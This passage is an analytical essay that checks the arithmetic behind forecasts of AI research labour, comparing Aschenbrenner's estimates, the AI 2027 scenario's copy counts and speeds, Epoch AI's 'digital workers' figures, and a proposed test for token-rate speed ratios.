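Aschenbrenner's estimate for 2027 is in a footnote to Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence*. He assumed that a leading company would have tens of millions of chips, each equivalent to an A100 and costing about $1 per hour. In 2024, a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens from GPT-4 Turbo. If prices per token stay about the same, the chips can generate roughly a trillion tokens per hour. A person who thinks at 100 tokens per minute gets through 6,000 in an hour:

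10¹² ÷ 6,000 ≈ 170 million

He rounded this to 200 million and set aside half the chips for experiments, which left 100 million "human-researcher-equivalents". The same chips would equal only about 17 million at Steinhardt's human rate.

The number of tokens per task makes an even larger difference. Aschenbrenner expected future models to use more tokens on each problem but thought that his figure of 100 tokens per minute already covered this. That holds only if a model can do an hour of human work with 6,000 tokens. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a programming task that takes a person an hour. If AI researchers needed that many tokens for an hour's worth of human work, the 100 million would fall to between 500,000 and 5 million.

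Aschenbrenner also suggested running fewer copies at higher speed, such as 1 million at 100 times human speed instead of the original number at five times. The factor of five is GPT-4's speed at release divided by his estimate of human speed, 100 tokens per minute. GPT-4 was about as fast as a person by Steinhardt's estimate of human speed.

The figure of 1 million also seems mistaken. If each copy works at five times human speed, 100 million human-equivalents are 20 million copies. Under Steinhardt's k² rule, making each copy 20 times faster reduces the number of copies by a factor of about 90, which leaves about 220,000. Aschenbrenner gets 1 million only by starting from 100 million copies, which counts the fivefold speed twice.

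None of this affects his main conclusion very much. He expected a million times more research effort to speed up algorithmic progress only about tenfold, because researchers need chips for experiments and the AIs would have no more of them than people do. He wrote that the exact numbers don't matter much, which is reasonable because even 500,000 AI researchers would be about a thousand times as many as the few hundred people he compared them with. The conclusion depends far more on whether AIs can do the research and how long they have to wait for experiments, neither of which can be worked out from a token count.

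### Copies and speeds in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AIs take over its research during 2027. In the supplement on computing power, Dean shows that the speed of these AIs depends heavily on how many copies the operator runs at once. He imagines 1,000 specialised chips that could run a model with 10 trillion weights either as 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second each or as 1,000 copies at 1,350. If a person thinks at 10 words per second, the slow copies are 3.4 times as fast as a person and the fast ones about 100 times as fast, but the fast copies together generate only about a fifteenth as many tokens as the slow ones.

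The scenario and its supplement give several combinations of the number of copies and their speed, which can be compared by converting words to tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, 10 words per second is 13.3 tokens per second.

| Date and source | Copies | Tokens per second, each | Multiple of human thinking speed | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter, Dean's table | 300,000 | 230 | 17 | 69 million |
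| March, scenario | 200,000 | 400 | 30 | 80 million |
| Third quarter, Dean's table | 500,000 | 360 | 27 | 180 million |
| September, scenario | 300,000 | 667 | 50 | 200 million |
| Fourth quarter, Dean's table | 600,000 | 430 | 32 | 258 million |
| End of 2027, Dean's summary | 1 million | 667 | 50 | 667 million |

In March and September, the scenario has fewer but faster copies than the table, and the totals are similar. But the summary's token total is 2.6 times the table's for the last quarter. Perhaps the summary describes the end of December and the table gives a three-month average, but Dean doesn't explain the difference.

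The scenario and its notes also differ on how many copies of a model equal one human coder. In the scenario, OpenBrain's 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3 are equivalent in March 2027 to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, or four copies per coder. In the notes, Kokotajlo and Lifland put the number at roughly eight copies per coder, which would make the 200,000 copies equivalent to about 25,000 coders.

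Halving the number of coders would hardly change the story. Even 50,000 coders who do the work of 1.5 million at normal speed make OpenBrain's algorithms improve only four times as fast, because of other bottlenecks and diminishing returns. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an August 2026 interview, Lifland said the team had made most of the computing forecasts early and could adjust them later without changing much else.

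### Task time as a milestone

The main milestone in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the forecast behind the scenario, is a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the coding involved in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many of these AIs as it has engineers, using 5% of its computing power. Lifland and Jurkovic specify that the AI must complete tasks in one-thirtieth of the time, but need not write or "think" 30 times faster.

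The AIs of early 2025 did not yet meet that standard. Lifland and Jurkovic found them roughly five times as fast as people on METR's tasks. To allow time for AIs to become fast and cheap enough, the pair added about four months to one of their forecasts, with a range from two weeks to two and a half years.

The scenario makes this distinction less consistently. Its notes describe Agent-3's factor of 30 as a thinking speed, while its main text describes it as a working speed. The two can be equal if several copies share each coder's work so well that the extra tokens take no extra time, but few programming jobs can be divided that well.

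The forecasters have since changed both their dates and their milestone. In May 2025, Lifland moved his two model-based medians for the superhuman coder from 2027 and 2028 to 2029 and 2030. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) then put full automation of coding three to five years later than the original model had. A main reason was its assumption that AI would speed up research less before that point. By AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo had moved his median earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

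The new milestone is the "Automated Coder", which arrives when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The definition doesn't include a speed or a number of workers.

In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* introduced a forecasting method based on how much AI speeds up a company's engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that the speed-up is 2 now and will be 20 at the milestone, and that the speed-up minus one doubles every five months. That quantity must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The forecast becomes 13 months if engineers already work four times as fast, the average answer in an Anthropic staff survey, and 44 months if the current speed-up is 1.04, the low end of METR's second trial.

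The starting value is therefore very uncertain. Developers in METR's first trial were wrong even about whether AI was saving them time, and METR thinks its newer figures are too low. But better measurements of how long work takes can reduce this uncertainty, and the method doesn't require converting tokens into human thought.

### Epoch AI's digital workers

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run with an existing model, GPT-5, counting only tasks that AIs could already do.

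Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's daily token count in two ways. The first used computing capacity. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s for running models, enough for roughly 10²⁵ FLOP per day, or 17 to 100 trillion tokens at 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. The second used 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day, averaging 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for developers who use the model through their own software, for a total of about 20 trillion tokens. The combined estimate was 19 trillion.

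The number of workers depends on what a day of human work is worth in tokens:

| A workday is worth | Basis | Digital workers |
|---|---|---|
| 240,000 tokens | thinking at 380 words per minute for eight hours | 80 million |
| 800,000 to 8 million tokens | GPT-5's use on METR's programming tasks | 2.4 to 24 million |

Epoch AI combined these estimates into a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The top of the interval is 750 times the bottom. Epoch AI also divided OpenAI's computing power by an estimate for the brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and got about 100,000 workers. It called this around 500 times smaller than its first estimate, but 7 million is only 70 times 100,000.

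The estimate also depends on whether the tokens include those a model only reads. The examples from SemiAnalysis suggested 7 to 30 million tokens per workday with reading, and 23,000 to 100,000 without it. Dividing 19 trillion by these gives 0.6 to 2.7 million workers in the first case and 190 to 830 million in the second. Neither result is a better estimate than Epoch AI's, since the work and the model were different. But they show that a forecaster has to count the same kind of token in the total as in the figure per workday.

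Epoch AI warned against concluding that 7 million people were about to lose their jobs. Mo Putera, who worked out the token estimates from SemiAnalysis's examples, doubted that such warnings help. He thought that everyone just skims the headline numbers, and that worker-equivalents read this way probably mislead more than they inform.

He has a point, because "7 million workers" invites a comparison with the world's largest employer, which has 2.1 million, and Epoch AI made that comparison itself. But unlike an employer's staff, who do whatever the job requires, these AI workers do only the tasks that suit them. Using Epoch AI's figures, one could also express the same capacity as 19 to 190 million one-hour programming tasks per day. This estimate is just as uncertain, but it specifies the kind of work and is harder to mistake for a number of employees.

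### A test for rough ratios

Steinhardt argued that speed ratios are informative, especially when large, though he didn't think of a fast model as a sped-up human. At 125 times human speed, a model could do in minutes what takes a person a day, provided it can do the work. A large ratio also leaves room for error. If 125 is too high by a factor of ten, the model is still more than 12 times as fast as a person, but if a ratio of 5 is too high by the same factor, the model takes twice as long as a person.

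This suggests a test for any task that the model can do as well as the person. Take the rate ratio and divide it by three corrections:

- **Human rate:** how many times faster the person may work than the chosen rate implies
- **Tokens per task:** how many tokens the model needs for each token the person would need at that corrected rate
- **Waiting:** the model's total time divided by the time it spends generating

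If the ratio is above 1 even with the least favourable plausible value for each input, it supports the claim that the model finishes sooner. A claim that the model finishes ten times sooner needs a ratio above 10 with the same values. If plausible values put the ratio on both sides of the threshold, someone has to time the task to test the claim.

The table applies the test to a model that generates 100 tokens per second and a person who types 60 words per minute.

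| | Translation, unfavourable | Programming, unfavourable | Programming, favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate ratio | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Human rate | ÷ 2.7 | ÷ 6.3 | ÷ 6.3 |
| Tokens per task | ÷ 4 | ÷ 33 | ÷ 3.3 |
| Waiting | ÷ 1.2 | ÷ 1.1 | none |
| Result | about 6 | about 0.3 | about 3.6 |

The translation is 3,000 words long. In the case least favourable to the model, the translator dictates at the speed of ordinary speech without pausing, while the model writes three tokens of reasoning for each token of the translation and spends 30 seconds looking up terms. The model is still about six times as fast, so the ratio passes the test. Real translators do pause, and Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 translates with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest.

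This comparison covers only the time until the draft is ready. Reading both the original and the translation at 300 words per minute takes 20 minutes, slightly longer than the tireless translator needs for the whole job. If someone has to check the draft this way, the ratio no longer passes the test.

The programming columns use a one-hour task, a human thinking speed of 380 words per minute and Epoch AI's range for GPT-5. The unfavourable case includes 20 minutes of waiting for tests. The results fall on both sides of 1, so a rate ratio of 75 doesn't show whether the model or the person finishes first. The fivefold advantage that Lifland and Jurkovic found on METR's tasks is better evidence because it comes from measured times.

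At 750 tokens per second, the rate ratio rises to about 560 and the speed-up in the unfavourable programming case to 1.4. The model is then faster even in that case, as Steinhardt's argument predicts for a larger ratio. But the 20 minutes of tests still limit the speed-up to 3, so a ratio of 560 supports little more than the claim that the model is faster.

Waiting for people limits the benefit of large ratios in the same way. Steinhardt guessed that a model in 2030 would do several days' worth of human work before it needed feedback. Suppose it does three eight-hour days' worth, and a person then takes an hour to give feedback. At five times human speed, the model works for 4.8 hours between replies and is about four times as fast as a person overall. At 125 times human speed, it works for less than 12 minutes between replies and is about 20 times as fast overall. Generating text 25 times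 faster therefore increases the work it gets done only about fivefold.

### Where a rough ratio works

A rough ratio works well when typing takes most of the time. For typing up handwritten notes or entering the same details in a hundred forms, 75 is a good first estimate of the speedup if the model can read the originals reliably. People misuse the ratio when they apply it to all keyboard work. Instant typing would save the developers in Xia's study only about 5% of their time.

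Ratios based on reading speed help us judge whether people can keep up with a model's output. In Dean's forecast for the last quarter of 2027, each copy writes about 19,000 words per minute, as much as 65 people can read. Reading everything from 600,000 copies would take 39 million people working around the clock. Even if this estimate is ten times too high, no company could employ enough readers. In *AI 2027*, weaker AIs monitor most of the text.

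People can read more of a model's output than they can check. Experts took 109 minutes per task to review GPT-5's work on GDPval, about 24 times as long as the model took to produce it. In the AI 2027 scenario, people need several days to double-check what Agent-3 does in one day.

Comparing the same model at two speeds does not require a human rate. GPT-5.6 Sol generates up to 14 times as many tokens per second in Ultrafast mode as in standard mode, with the same tokenizer and the same typical number of tokens per task. The ratio accurately describes how much sooner the model finishes a long text, but not how much sooner an agent finishes a job that includes tests, web searches or questions to a person.

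Comparing the token rates of different models is riskier. Aschenbrenner wrote that Gemini 1.5 Flash was about ten times as fast as the original GPT-4, with similar results on reasoning tests. He was right to compare quality as well as speed, but Flash would finish tasks about ten times as fast only if both models needed about the same number of tokens.

A token rate alone can also show that a model is too slow to react as fast as a person. At 100 tokens per second, a model generates 30 tokens in 300 milliseconds, roughly the time a person takes to react to an event. If its shortest useful command is 50 tokens, the model can't react that quickly.

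A model with a high token rate can still react slowly. GPT-6 Astra took 2.46 seconds to start its answer at low effort, and a higher token rate would not remove the part of that delay spent reading the prompt. Whatever the model controls may also be slow. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes a forecast of AIs that take in information and act at 10 to 100 times human speed. In that forecast, the physical world or the software they work with may respond too slowly for them to use that speed.
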